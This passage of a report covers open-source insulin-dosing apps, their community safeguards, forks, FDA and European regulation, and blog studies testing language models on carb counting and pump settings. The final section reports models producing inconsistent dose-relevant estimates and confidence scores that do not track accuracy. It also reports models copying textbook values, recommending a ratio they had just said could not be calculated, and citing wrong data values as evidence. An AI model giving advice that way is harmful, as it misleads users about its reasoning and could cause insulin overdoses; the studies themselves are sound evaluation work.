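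If the user still doesn't update, AAPS restricts its own functions. The release notes are inconsistent about which restriction applies. Their introduction describes a switch to open loop, in which AAPS only makes suggestions, but the March 2025 entry describes a switch to low glucose suspend, in which it can still cut insulin. The difference matters at night, because a sleeping user can't act on a suggestion. The March 2025 entry is probably correct, because it describes a deliberate change.

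This system reaches many people who never read a forum, but it has gaps. The app doesn't expire on a phone that stays offline. For people whose phones are too old for the latest version, the developers have released older versions with only the expiry check changed. As of version 3.4, someone with an Android 11 phone had to stay on version 3.3.2.1, without any of the later safety fixes.

Other warnings reach people only if they follow the community. The AAPS developers announce releases on Facebook. Loop and Learn publishes a newsletter and holds open online meetings twice a month. The newsletter's January 2026 issue covered a new Loop release, problems with one type of disposable pump and advice on phone security.

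### What volunteers do and refuse to do

AAPS users who ask for help usually get a reply within a few hours, and they can send log files to the developers if they suspect a fault. *Advanced Features of Open-Source AID Apps for Diabetes Care* (Alvarez, 2025) points diabetes educators to support groups and developer chats for each system. Loop and Learn's list of healthcare providers willing to work with open-source users reached 400 entries in December 2025.

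Volunteers won't give out exam answers, but a user who is stuck can post a screenshot of the question, explain their choices, and get hints. Volunteers also won't supply a finished copy of AAPS, even to someone who is struggling to build it.

The quality of the help probably varies. The Trio project encourages people who have got the system working to "pay it forward" by answering questions in the support groups, so some helpers may be fairly new themselves. This mattered more when Trio was new, because users' safety then depended partly on who replied to them. The early documentation was unfinished, and the project told users not to rely on it alone but to contact the community to make sure they set the system up safely.

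### Forks and project splits

The exam, the expiry date and the code review protect only people who use the official version. Anyone can fork the code and remove a safeguard, and nobody has to approve the fork before other people install it. Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* describes most forks as small and private, but says that occasionally one becomes the version everybody runs. The author thinks this has worked so far because other developers could read the changes, which they can't do if the change is a language model.

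The best-documented split is between iAPS and Trio. Ivan Valkou wrote the original app, FreeAPS X. Other developers built on that code, which the iAPS project calls "stale", and renamed the app after thousands of changes. After version 3.0.0 of iAPS came out, a group split off to start Trio. Trio's introductory page gives the reason as "differing views on development, open source, and peer review".

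The page doesn't identify who held which view. It includes a request for volunteers to review code, test it and manage releases, which suggests that Trio's founders wanted more review than they had at iAPS. But this is only Trio's account, and the iAPS developers might describe the split differently.

The split shows that developers who disagree with how a project reviews its code can't overrule the maintainers, but can leave and take a copy of the code with them. This gives users a choice, but a fix in one project doesn't automatically reach people using the other. Users also have to judge which project is safer, with no single authority to ask. ADCES, the American association of diabetes educators, recognises AAPS, Loop and Trio as the "Big 3" that skilled volunteers keep current, and warns that most other options are not thoroughly tested or kept up to date. BC Diabetes, the Vancouver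 clinic, still planned to use iAPS in a trial in 2026.

The projects continued to cooperate after the split. LoopKit's *Releases* shows that in 2026 Loop added a contributor guide that its developers adapted from Trio's.

### Finished builds passed to other people

Some people do share finished apps. One developer distributes a personal fork of Loop, MyLoop With Watch, to immediate family through TestFlight, Apple's service for sharing test versions of apps. The fork lets an Apple Watch take over insulin dosing when the phone is too far from the pump, most often overnight. This is a big change to a safety-critical system, because a fault in the handover could leave both devices dosing at once, or neither. The code is public, but the relatives don't have to build the app or read anything about it before using it.

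The community accepts sharing more readily for apps that only handle glucose data. xDrip4iOS, which reads glucose sensors, lets someone with a paid Apple developer account build the app and invite selected testers. That person is then responsible for updates and for managing access.

Closed-source forks are a bigger problem. Diabettech describes people forking an insulin system, closing the source and giving builds to testers through TestFlight, although it names no project and gives no numbers. The testers can't see which safeguards the developer has kept, and nobody outside the project can review the code. The testers also depend on one developer for every fix. If the developer adds them as internal testers, Apple has a list of who received the app, which is more than the open projects have. But Diabettech notes that Apple's rules allow drug-dosage calculators only from approved bodies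 such as drug manufacturers, hospitals and universities, and no one distributing a fork qualifies.

BC Diabetes also gives patients an app they haven't built, but it replaces the community's rules with its own. Its staff configure the app and follow up with the patient, and it tells patients in its looping agreement that all do-it-yourself systems are experimental. Who builds the app probably matters less than whether anyone checks the settings and stays responsible for updates.

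### Whether the rules explain the good results

Self-building is probably not why average glucose control improves. CREATE participants and BC Diabetes patients didn't build their own apps, yet both groups spent more time in range. The community's training may still be necessary for people without the professional support that both groups had.

The training stages could reduce severe hypoglycaemia. In the Loop study, severe episodes were more common in the first three months than in the next three, and AAPS limits what the program can do during part of that early period. If wrong settings caused many of the early episodes, a few weeks of restricted use might have prevented some of them. But nobody has followed new AAPS users with the Loop study's weekly questions, so this is only a plausible guess.

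The rules also select careful users, because someone who spends weeks studying for an exam is likely to be careful with insulin anyway. An exam can teach the people who pass and also turn others away, so the two explanations overlap.

Some people are excluded for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. Some doubt their technical ability. Others may not be able to afford a pump, a sensor or a suitable phone, or may not read English well. In the Greek edition of the AAPS documentation, the heading that tells people to build the app themselves is in Greek, but the explanation below it is in English. In the Lithuanian edition, the release notes are almost entirely in English. The projects have removed some barriers. For example, AAPS explains how blind people can build and use the app with a screen reader.

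The effort may protect some of these people from a system they would misuse, but it also keeps out people with poor glucose control who could benefit a lot. Nobody knows how many people are in each group.

A randomised trial could separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. Researchers would give new users the same software and support, then have half work through the staged objectives and let the other half close the loop as soon as they had set up the software. If 5% of new users had a severe episode in their first three months, as in the Loop study, the trial would need about 900 people in each group, far more than CREATE had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. An ethics committee might also object to removing the stages.

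A simpler option is to compare people who joined AAPS before and after building became easier. AAPS added browser building in August 2025 but kept its training stages. If the good record comes mainly from selecting people willing to struggle with programming tools, the later group should have severe episodes more often. If the training matters more, the two groups should do about equally well. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because sensors, pumps and the software have changed too.

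AAPS also records the date a user completes each objective. If users donated those dates with their glucose data, researchers could see whether problems become more common when the program gains a new power. They could also see where people give up, as long as those people agreed to share their data before starting.

BC Diabetes' *FINESSE* (2026), a planned crossover trial, may show how well the software works for less attentive users. It will compare standard Loop, a modified version of Loop, and iAPS in Loop users aged 13 to 70 who rarely enter carbohydrates and have poor glucose control. The trial had not started recruiting by 22 January 2026. Good results would suggest that the software doesn't need unusually careful users, but they wouldn't show how less attentive users would do if they set it up alone.

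## How regulators and medical bodies responded

Regulators can enforce their rules, while the community relies on people choosing to follow its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has warned people who build their own insulin systems, but it has apparently never taken enforcement action against them. In 2023, it cleared a commercial version of one of their algorithms.

### The FDA's warning of May 2019

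The FDA disclosed the overdose in May 2019 and warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorised glucose sensors, pumps and automated dosing systems, or combining devices not intended for use together. It listed coma, ketoacidosis and death among the possible results.

The regulator used the word "illegally" only about selling. It said manufacturers were illegally marketing unauthorised devices, including sensors that some patients built into home-made systems. It described the patients as people who wanted a particular system or needed to save money, and who might not fully understand the risks. It advised them to use only devices it had reviewed, and to talk to their doctor and insurer if cost was the obstacle.

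The FDA announced no action against any user or volunteer developer, and there appears to be no public record of any since, though a private letter to a developer might never become public. The lack of known action isn't permission, because the FDA did not state in its warning that building a system for yourself is lawful. But the agency clearly wasn't trying to shut the community down. The Loop Observational Study was still enrolling people when the warning came out, and the FDA later accepted its data as evidence.

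The warning also pointed to an alternative, a new kind of pump that the FDA had authorised three months earlier to work with other companies' products.

### Separate classes for sensors, pumps and algorithms

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, from class I for the lowest risk to class III for the highest. It had previously either cleared an insulin pump on its own, in class II, or approved it as part of a fixed system, in class III. A company that changed the sensor in a fixed system had to submit the whole system again. *Tidepool’s Regulatory Journey*, a case study from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), reports that by 2015 the FDA expected many automated systems and knew that reviewing them this way would be too slow.

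The FDA created a class II category for each component of an automated insulin system. Dexcom (2018) announced the first sensor authorisation. The first pump and algorithm followed in 2019, according to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of first interoperable insulin pump* (2019) and *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable, automated insulin dosing controller* (2020).

| Component | FDA's name for the category | First device | Date made public or authorised |
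|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Dexcom G6 | 27 March 2018 |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | 14 February 2019 |
| Algorithm | Interoperable automated glycaemic controller | Tandem Control-IQ | 13 December 2019 |

Each of these devices went through the "de novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. With each decision, the FDA set "special controls", the requirements that every later device of that type must meet. The controls for pumps cover accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity. The FDA also checked that the Tandem pump failed safely if it lost contact with other devices. Later manufacturers can use a quicker route, called 510(k), by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

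*From DIY to FDA* (Giron, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, argues that organised patients put pressure on manufacturers and prompted the FDA to turn to modular standards. This argument has some official support. When announcing the pump category, the FDA's commissioner said the agency had "heard from the patient community" that being able to customise their devices mattered to them. DiMe also reports that the agency consulted Tidepool, whose head, Howard Look, had led the 2013 discussion that produced the "We Are Not Waiting" slogan.

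But the FDA's pump announcement doesn't mention home-built systems, and the agency's workload gave it a reason of its own to act. OpenAPS went public only in February 2015, so the wave of systems the FDA expected that year was probably commercial. Much of the campaigning also came from larger organisations. JDRF's *FDA Approval Means More Choices for our T1D Community* describes a push by the charity, the Helmsley Charitable Trust and technology companies, including a workshop with regulators in April 2018. By then the FDA had already created the sensor category. Patient organisations clearly influenced the policy, and the builders had shown that mixing components could work. Whether the FDA would have done the same without the builders is unknown.

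The categories also give patients less choice than the word "interoperable" suggests, because they allow companies to connect their devices but don't require it. Dexcom lists the products that work with the G6 and states that the sensor isn't cleared to connect to anything else in the United States. *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021), by an international group of clinicians, pointed out that no authority could force device makers to cooperate. Tidepool soon ran into this problem.

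### Tidepool Loop's route to clearance

In 2018 Tidepool announced that it would turn the community's Loop app into a regulated product that people could download from Apple's App Store. The FDA received its application on 17 December 2020 and cleared it 767 days later, on 23 January 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. Look told T1D Exchange that nobody should apply in the middle of a pandemic, because one contact at the agency had about 900 COVID-19 tests to review.

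Tidepool sought clearance using data from the Loop Observational Study instead of running a new clinical trial. The data covered 872 people and 483 person-years, including 266 people who were already using Loop when they enrolled. The study had no control group, whereas two randomised trials with 269 participants in total supported Control-IQ, the product Tidepool used for comparison. Innolitics, a medical-software firm, reproduces the clearance letter and Tidepool's summary of the evidence.

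Only 175 of the 872 had used Loop in roughly the way the new product would allow. They were at least six years old, used one of two types of insulin, and kept their settings within Tidepool's new limits at least 90% of the time. This group had 42.3 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years, more than twice the 18.7 that Lum and colleagues reported for new users over six months.

That result is awkward for a product whose main change was safer limits, but the limits probably didn't cause it. The group had only 23 episodes, and 13 of them happened to the 26 people who had had a severe low in the three months before they enrolled or started Loop. A few high-risk people can easily double the rate in a group this small. The group's rate had also been much higher before Loop, at 192, although that figure, like the full study's pre-Loop figure, depends on people's memories. The data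 can't show whether the new limits make anyone safer.

The FDA was not fully satisfied either. The agency wrote in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a later version of Tidepool Loop that uncertainty had remained about the product's risks and benefits in a wider population. It planned to order a safety study once the product was on sale.

### What changed from the community version

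| | Community Loop | Tidepool Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Anyone who builds it | People aged six or over with type 1 diabetes and a prescription |
| First settings | The user enters them, with or without advice | A healthcare provider sets them |
| Range of settings | Wider than Tidepool allows | Fixed outer limits, with warnings before the user reaches them |
| Training | Optional reading | Compulsory lessons in the app |
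| Extra insulin for high glucose | Can include automatic boluses | Automatic basal changes, but the user must confirm each bolus |
| Pumps | Whatever volunteers get working | Only models that pass agreed tests |
| Reports of harm | Voluntary | The company must report serious harm it learns about |

The limits are still fairly generous. Users can set Loop's glucose target anywhere between 87 and 180 mg/dL, whereas Control-IQ's targets were fixed.

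Tidepool also ran every new build through more than 2,900 automated tests. Fifty-one people tried the app in a simulated setting to test whether they could use it safely, and outside specialists tried to break into it. Tidepool gave the FDA a list of every software component in the product, a task the ELISA volunteers had dropped for OpenAPS.

The FDA agreed in advance to a procedure for adding new pumps and sensors without another application. A significant change outside that procedure, such as a new way of calculating doses, would need a new application. Volunteers can release such a change whenever they think it is ready.

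### The search for a pump and the launch of twiist

Even after Tidepool Loop was cleared, the terms of the clearance barred Tidepool from distributing the app until it had a pump that met the agreed standards. Tidepool had tested the app only with a prototype. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that in 2023 Medtronic and Tidepool stopped developing a compatible pump, and that Insulet was putting all its available resources into its own Omnipod products.

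By 2026, volunteers had gotten Insulet's Omnipod 5 to work with community Loop in a closed test. Besides a working connection, Tidepool needed a plan for each device that covered contracts with the manufacturer and settled who would investigate complaints and report injuries.

DEKA, an American engineering company, solved the problem by rewriting Tidepool's algorithm in another programming language and putting it inside DEKA's own pump. The FDA received DEKA's application on 22 December 2023 and cleared it on 13 March 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K234055*. The review took 82 days, partly because DEKA could rely on Tidepool's clinical evidence and had to prove only that its copy behaved the same way.

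DEKA ran both versions through about a million random simulated days. The results were equivalent on 99.76% of those days. On the other 0.24%, or roughly 2,400 days, tiny rounding differences had pushed a number across a threshold and changed what happened next. DEKA reviewed each case and concluded that its algorithm had worked as intended. The FDA accepted this, but noted that Tidepool Loop still wasn't on sale, so the planned safety study had not begun. Because the new version relied on the same evidence and left the same uncertainty, the agency said it would order a study of that version too.

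Sequel Med Tech sells the pump and algorithm together as twiist, which became available across the United States after a limited launch, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide*. At launch it worked only with Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor. In 2026 Sequel added the Eversense 365, a sensor users can wear for a year, diaTribe's *twiist* reports. By October 2026 twiist had also been cleared for type 2 diabetes, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*.

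Tidepool may not remain the only supplier of algorithms for the twiist pump. In January 2026 the French company Diabeloop (2026) announced that Sequel would add Diabeloop's DBLG2 algorithm to twiist, with a US launch planned for 2027. The companies presented this as more choice for patients, while Diabettech's *A "twiist" of Fate* interprets it as a move away from Tidepool. Either could be right, but the FDA's separate categories were meant to allow a pump to run two companies' algorithms.

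Tidepool originally planned an App Store download that would work with several makes of pump. In late 2026 its algorithm still appears to be available to patients only through the twiist pump. The volunteers' code did become available by ordinary prescription, but this took more than six years and the code ended up tied to one pump.

### Own use and supply in European and British law

In the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning what its maker says it is for. The EU's guidance, MDCG 2019-11, helps manufacturers apply this test. Diabettech interprets the guidance to mean that running the calculation on a phone rather than a distant server makes no difference. An app whose developers say it automates insulin delivery is therefore a medical device, even if the developers are volunteers.

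The usual defence of home-built systems is that nobody supplies them, because source code is not a finished device. On this view, the person who compiles the code is the manufacturer and is making the device for their own use, which the law was not written to control. The AAPS project gives its users much the same explanation. These are interpretations by people in the community, not rulings by a court or regulator.

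The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines making a device available on the market as supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Charging nothing is therefore not a defence in itself, but a parent who builds an app for a relative could reasonably argue that this isn't commercial. Diabettech takes the stricter view that anyone who builds even part of a system for somebody else is a manufacturer.

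*Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery* (Downey, Quigley and colleagues, 2023), written by legal scholars and others, sets out the rules on how much scrutiny a system needs once someone supplies it, and how those rules would probably apply.

| Rule | What the official text provides | How commentators apply it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Rule 11, on software that informs treatment decisions | Class IIb if it could cause serious deterioration in health, class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Downey and colleagues: probably class III. Diabettech: class IIa or IIb |
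| EU Rule 22, on treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines treatment | Class III | Downey and colleagues: class III, if this rule applies |
| Rule 9, from older EU law that Great Britain still uses | Class IIb for devices that control other class IIb treatment devices | Downey and colleagues: most likely class IIb, because insulin pumps are in class IIb |

Downey and colleagues have a better argument than Diabettech about how the EU's Rule 11 classifies automated insulin software. Diabettech chooses class IIb because a wrong decision could cause severe hypoglycaemia. But severe hypoglycaemia can also kill, and a risk of death puts software in class III. This would make the EU stricter than the United States, where Tidepool Loop is in the middle class.

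A volunteer project would also find it hard to follow Tidepool's route in Europe. The EU lets a company rely on evidence from an equivalent product, but for a high-risk device the company needs a contract giving it full access to the other manufacturer's technical documents. A competitor has little reason to sign one. As of November 2023, Great Britain did not require such a contract, although the government had proposed tightening its rules.

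### Where added AI features would fall

The same distinction between personal use and supplying others affects people who add language models to these systems. Diabettech discusses three arrangements. A user can copy their data into a chatbot and paste the answer back. An app can send the data to a model through the user's own paid account. Or the project can run a service that does everything for its users.

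Only a project that runs the service supplies something to other people, so on Diabettech's reading only that project becomes a manufacturer. But running the service is also the only way a project can see what the model told people, notice when an update has made the advice worse, and go back to an earlier version. If this reading is correct, the law gives volunteers a reason to choose arrangements in which nobody can check the advice. Keeping the records needed for these checks would also make the project responsible for a large store of health data.

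Apple's rule on drug-dose calculators, guideline 1.4.2, also applies. According to Diabettech, it accepts calculators from hospitals and similar bodies, as well as ones approved by the FDA or a foreign equivalent. Apple wants to know that someone will support the app over the long term. The rule is company policy, not law, but it can keep an app from reaching the public without any regulator's involvement. It doesn't stop people from building Loop for their own phones.

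### What medical bodies tell clinicians

Clinicians have a different problem, because a patient may already be using one of these systems when they walk into the clinic. Braune and colleagues brought together 44 health professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries to agree on advice, which *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* printed in January 2022. They did not recommend open-source systems for everyone or prefer them to commercial ones. They advised clinicians to:

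- discuss approved systems as well, and explain that open-source ones are unregulated
- consider raising the subject themselves, if local law allows it
- keep providing approved pumps and sensors to people who plan to use them in an open-source system
- help with settings if they have the experience, or refer the patient to someone who does
- record what they discussed, and report any harm to the authorities.

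The group acknowledged that no large randomised trial had reported when it wrote this. It argued that withholding information about an effective treatment also needs ethical justification. It was much less certain about the law, and found no precedent for whether the programmer, device maker, clinician or patient would be accountable if a user came to harm. It told clinicians not to break local law, but argued that authorities should clarify or reconsider rules that made ethical and effective treatment unlawful.

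Diabetes Canada goes further, telling clinicians to support whichever method of insulin delivery the patient chooses and to include do-it-yourself systems among the options they discuss. It also warns them against guessing which patients will cope, because some people whom clinicians had considered unsuitable for commercial automated systems did better than patients they had thought well educated and good with technology. Clinicians can direct patients to the community's instructions and check their pump settings before automated insulin delivery begins, but patients are encouraged to build the systems themselves.

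American advice has been more cautious. In the early 2020s, the American Diabetes Association told clinicians in its standards of care that they couldn't prescribe these systems but should help keep users safe. Downs gave American diabetes educators similar advice in 2025. Braune and colleagues report that charities and patient groups in different countries also disagreed about clinicians' legal position.

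In practice, the advice differs mostly in whether the clinician or the patient raises the subject first. A Canadian clinician can suggest an open-source system to someone who has never heard of one, while a more cautious clinician waits for the patient to mention it, which favours patients who already read the forums. All of the advice lets clinicians check the settings, which the software can't do.

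### Tolerance or enforcement

The first argument for enforcement is that volunteers don't have to do the work that approval requires, such as testing whether ordinary people can use their app safely, paying outsiders to test its security and reporting injuries. The person at risk also hasn't always chosen to use the system, since at least a fifth of users are 19 or younger and many of them have one that their parents built. Patients now have less reason not to wait for an approved system, too. Nobody could buy a system like this in 2015, but an American with type 1 diabetes can now get a version of Loop on prescription.

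Supporters of tolerance can answer that last point fairly well. People in many countries still can't get or afford a commercial system. The FDA's conditions for DEKA's version also exclude children under six, pregnant women and people who take certain other diabetes drugs. The trials and cohort studies suggest that open-source systems improve glucose control, so taking them away would also do harm.

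Enforcement against individual users could also make the systems more dangerous. People who feared a penalty would be less likely to report an overdose, and might hide the system from a doctor who could catch a wrong setting. Because the code is public and many people have copies, a ban would be more likely to stop updates to the code than to stop people from using it.

None of these arguments applies to a company that sells unauthorised sensors or to someone who hands out closed-source builds. A regulator could act against both and leave self-builders alone, and the FDA's 2019 warning is consistent with this.

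The developers who maintain the main projects are a harder case for regulators. The community reads the law as making each user the manufacturer, but a Loop user's copy can now update and build itself, so the maintainers can change how thousands of people receive insulin. A regulator could decide that the maintainers are the real suppliers. But few volunteers could afford the regulatory work that Tidepool had to do, and if the maintainers gave up, their users would be left with software that nobody was fixing.

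## Tests of language models on insulin decisions

Much of the public evidence on how language models handle insulin decisions comes from one person, Tim Street, who writes the Diabettech blog. In 2026 he published three studies that tested models on counting carbohydrates from photographs, on choosing pump settings from a week of data, and on the workflow of a paid app that asked chatbots to review a user's settings. The first two appeared on 15 and 22 April (Diabettech, 2026), and the third in August.

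Street has interests that could bias his results in either direction. He develops Boost, a variant of AAPS that Diabettech describes as helping to remove carb counting, so he is working on an alternative to some of the tools he tested. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse the second study and draft the paper, and two of the five models in that study were Anthropic's. He disclosed this and took no money from any vendor.

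Street also wrote the British guidance on the subject, *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* (January 2026), for a UK diabetes-technology network on whose committee he sits. The statement accepts chatbots as an aid for first carbohydrate estimates and for spotting patterns in glucose data. It tells people to carefully review any suggested change to doses or pump settings, and warns against relying on AI for urgent decisions. Street's April article cites it as saying that general-purpose models "must never be used as autonomous advisory calculators for insulin delivery", but the statement is milder and does not contain those words. The statement and the studies agree, but they shouldn't be counted as independent sources.

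### Carbohydrate estimates from photographs

The app calculates a meal bolus by dividing the carbohydrates the user enters by the insulin-to-carb ratio, which is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Counting carbohydrates is tedious. AJMC (2026) reports that Yao Qin, an AI researcher with type 1 diabetes, pauses before meals to search for each food and add up the carbohydrates. Estimating them from a photograph would be much quicker.

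For Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, Street sent each of 13 meal photographs to each of four models about 500 times, for 26,904 queries in total. He adapted the prompt from one iAPS already uses and set each model's randomness as low as it allowed. The insulin figures below assume one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate.

| Model | Typical variation between answers to the same photo | Largest gap for any one photo |
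|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 42.9 units |

The largest gap was for a plate of paella, which Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated at anywhere from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the dose would range from 5.5 to 48.4 units, a difference of 42.9 units.

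That is the gap between the two most extreme answers out of more than 500, so a user would rarely see either. It was also by far the largest gap for any photo. For half of the photos, the same model's answers differed by 4.7 units or less. Nobody knows how much carbohydrate was in the paella, so the result shows how much the answers varied but not how accurate they were. The paella was a restaurant dish, and Street set no reference value for it, according to a passage from his paper quoted by YeGoblynQueenne, a forum commenter.

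The models' accuracy could be checked on a cheese sandwich because the packet listed the bread's carbohydrate content. The sandwich contained 40 grams in total. Three models estimated about 28 grams, which would leave the user about 1.2 units of insulin short. Claude gave almost exactly that answer 510 times. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 grams, which would lead to a dose 3.4 units too high. Asking several times and comparing the answers would therefore reveal the problem with the paella but not with the sandwich.

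Street had packet labels or weighed portions for only five of the photos. For those five, none of Claude's answers would have caused a dosing error above 2 units, but 37% of GPT-5.4's would have. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 12% would have caused an error above 5 units. Five foods are too few to rank the models, but they show that a single answer can be dangerous.

Each model also gave a confidence score, as prompted, but the scores were almost useless. Claude's did not correlate with accuracy. Its average error was 17.3 grams when its score was above 0.85 and 9.1 grams when its score was lower. An app that shows such scores may make users trust wrong answers more.

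Extra photos don't necessarily solve the problem. In June 2026 Street tried Carbetic, a commercial app that uses three photos and advertises 3D scanning. Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting* reports that the app also had trouble estimating the size of the bread.

### Whether people count any better

Readers of the April study objected that people miscount too. One argued that Street should have shown the same photographs to people with diabetes, because an unreliable model might still be safer than an unaided guess. Street replied that researchers had already shown many times that people are inaccurate, and that the danger was the spread in a single model's answers, which a user never sees. He added that people's estimates generally vary much less, but his study had no human participants, so it can't support that claim.

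*Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications*, a 2025 comparison of apps with people who have type 1 diabetes, notes that data on people's estimates remain scarce. A poster from Carbsnap, which makes a carb-counting app, reports that almost 40% of estimates by people who weren't dietitians were off by more than 25 grams, or 2.5 units of insulin at Street's ratio. But Carbsnap treated the average of at least four dietitians' estimates from the same picture as the correct answer, so if a picture misled all the dietitians in the same way, their error would have counted as correct.

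Some results are more favourable to the models. Zagaroli's *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* found that ChatGPT's estimates were equivalent to clinicians' calculations within 5%, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's within 10%. Claude had the widest spread and the largest underestimates, almost the reverse of Street's ranking. The ranking probably depends on the foods, the prompt and the version of each model. An equivalence test is based on the average difference, so a model can pass while some of its estimates are far too high and others far too low. A person injects insulin for one meal at a time, so errors at different meals don't cancel out.

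epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) summarises an analysis by the US National Institutes of Health of four popular photo apps, using 102 meals weighed to a tenth of a gram. The apps missed about a third of the calories, mostly because they underestimated fat, but two of them had no significant error for carbohydrate. Averaged over many meals, a photo may therefore give a reasonable carbohydrate count, which fits Zagaroli's result and doesn't contradict Street's.

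The other main objection was that Street withheld information any sensible user would supply. One reader tells the chatbot the brand of food and usually gets a narrow range, such as 20 to 25 grams. Another always uses the same measured plate so the model can estimate portion size. Street answered that he had tested what many people do, and agreed that a photo alone wasn't enough.

Someone who names the product gives the model information that a photo can't show, and would probably get better answers. The same reader remarked that nobody should enter 480 grams if they have never eaten that much, and most users would notice such a high figure. But 74 grams for a sandwich is much easier to believe.

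The April models are also out of date, but newer ones haven't settled the question. *Almost AGI?*, a Diabettech follow-up published after the August study, says in its headline that the latest models "still haven't shown they can beat humans at carb counting". Street's current position is therefore more modest than his April warning that no model he tested was safe for unsupervised dosing, and he now accepts the comparison with humans that his critics had asked for.

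### Pump settings from a week of data

Settings are harder to check than meals because there is no packet label to compare them with. For Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding*, Street gave five models a week of glucose readings and hourly pump summaries from three people, and asked for a full set of settings. He made 1,950 requests. The main comparison used 750 of them, 50 for each pairing of model and user, and he does not break down the rest.

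All three users had tuned their own settings and had stable glucose control. He didn't tell the models those settings, to see what they could work out from the data.

The models mostly recommended similar settings for all three users. One user's insulin sensitivity factor was 45, and another's ranged from 91 to 163 over the day, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended between 49 and 51 for all of them. When Street asked two of the models for typical settings without giving them any data, they suggested a factor of 50 to 60. In 90% of cases, a model's recommendation was closer to its own average across the three users than to the actual settings of the user whose data it had. Street concluded that the models were repeating textbook values from their training.

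A textbook sensitivity factor is dangerous for someone who is unusually sensitive to insulin. The correction dose for high glucose is the distance from target divided by the sensitivity factor, so changing the factor from 91 to 50 makes each correction 1.8 times as large, and changing it from 163 to 50 makes it 3.3 times as large. This arithmetic suggests that people with a high factor are at greater risk of an overdose, although Street advises particular caution to people with a factor below 50.

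The models also recommended that the program count a dose as active for four or five hours, instead of the nine or ten the users had set. With the shorter setting, the program would stop counting insulin that might still be working and could deliver more on top of it.

Street then made 600 more requests that included the user's current settings. The recommended duration now exactly matched the user's nine or ten hours, and between 58% and 98% of the recommended carb ratios came within 10% of the user's own.

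However, two of the three users don't record their meals, so their carb ratios can't be worked out from their data. Claude Sonnet wrote in one answer that the ratio "cannot be meaningfully calculated from this dataset", but recommended one anyway. When it was given the current ratio, it recommended one close to it. The closer match therefore shows mainly that the models could copy a number. A user who entered a wrong ratio and asked for a second opinion could get the same wrong ratio back, along with reasons for using it.

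The reasons the models gave weren't reliable either. Models cited readings at particular times to justify their advice, and Street compared each one with the sensor data. No model got more than two thirds of the values right. Most of the wrong values appeared in the week's data, but at a different time. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 4.6 times as much as Sonnet 4.6, but it adapted less to each user and made more citation errors.

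The models did find real patterns, such as lows overnight and rises after meals. The study's main weakness is its standard for a correct answer. Good control shows that a person's settings work with their loop, but other settings might work too, because the loop corrects for some errors. The study also included only three users, and Street hadn't predicted the textbook effect when he registered his hypotheses. The effect is still convincing for the carb ratio, where the models had no data to reason from.

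### The TuneMyBG app

TuneMyBG, an Android app that cost £4.49 a month, packaged up to 30 days of a user's Nightscout data with their AAPS settings and supplied four prompts to paste into any chatbot. The user pasted the final answer back into the app, which checked it and displayed a verdict on each of 23 settings. As Street's April study advised, the app included the current settings in what the model was given and checked the model's answer.

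Street repeatedly put his own record through this process with eleven models, and Diabettech's *The world's first digital endo* reported the results in August 2026. Diabettech later gave the total as 490 runs. The record covered 14 days, with 86% of time in range and some lows just after midnight.

| Model | Changes recommended from the same record |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Lowered maximum insulin on board in 49 of 50 runs; 18 different combinations of that limit and the maximum basal rate |
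| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 different combinations of the two limits |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five different combinations |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 | Never changed either limit |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Changed the sensitivity factor in 20 of 48 runs, to 14 values between 30 and 180 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Raised the midnight basal rate in 16 runs and lowered it in seven |

Not all of this variation was dangerous. Street's maximum insulin on board was 25 units, and Gemini 3.6 Flash proposed anything from 4 to 15. Any of these lower limits would have reduced the risk of an overdose, though a very low limit can leave high glucose untreated. DeepSeek's answers for the sensitivity factor are more worrying. Street's factor was 56, so a value of 30 would nearly double each correction and a value of 180 would cut it by about two thirds.

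The models also interpreted the midnight lows differently. Opus and Sonnet almost always attributed them to insulin from earlier in the evening and left the overnight settings unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same explanation in 40 of 50 runs but still raised the glucose target. Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recommended a higher target, but in one run out of five it recommended less basal insulin instead, citing the same figure as evidence.

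The app's check caught none of this because it covered only the form of the answer. It confirmed that all 23 rows were present, that the chatbot had copied the current values correctly, and that the main recommendation was one of five permitted words. It accepted a sensitivity factor of 180 as well as one of 56. The app did reject answers with a missing bracket, which occurred in nine of 20 Opus runs. The source code wasn't public, so Street built his own version of the check, which agreed with the app on all 25 answers he compared.

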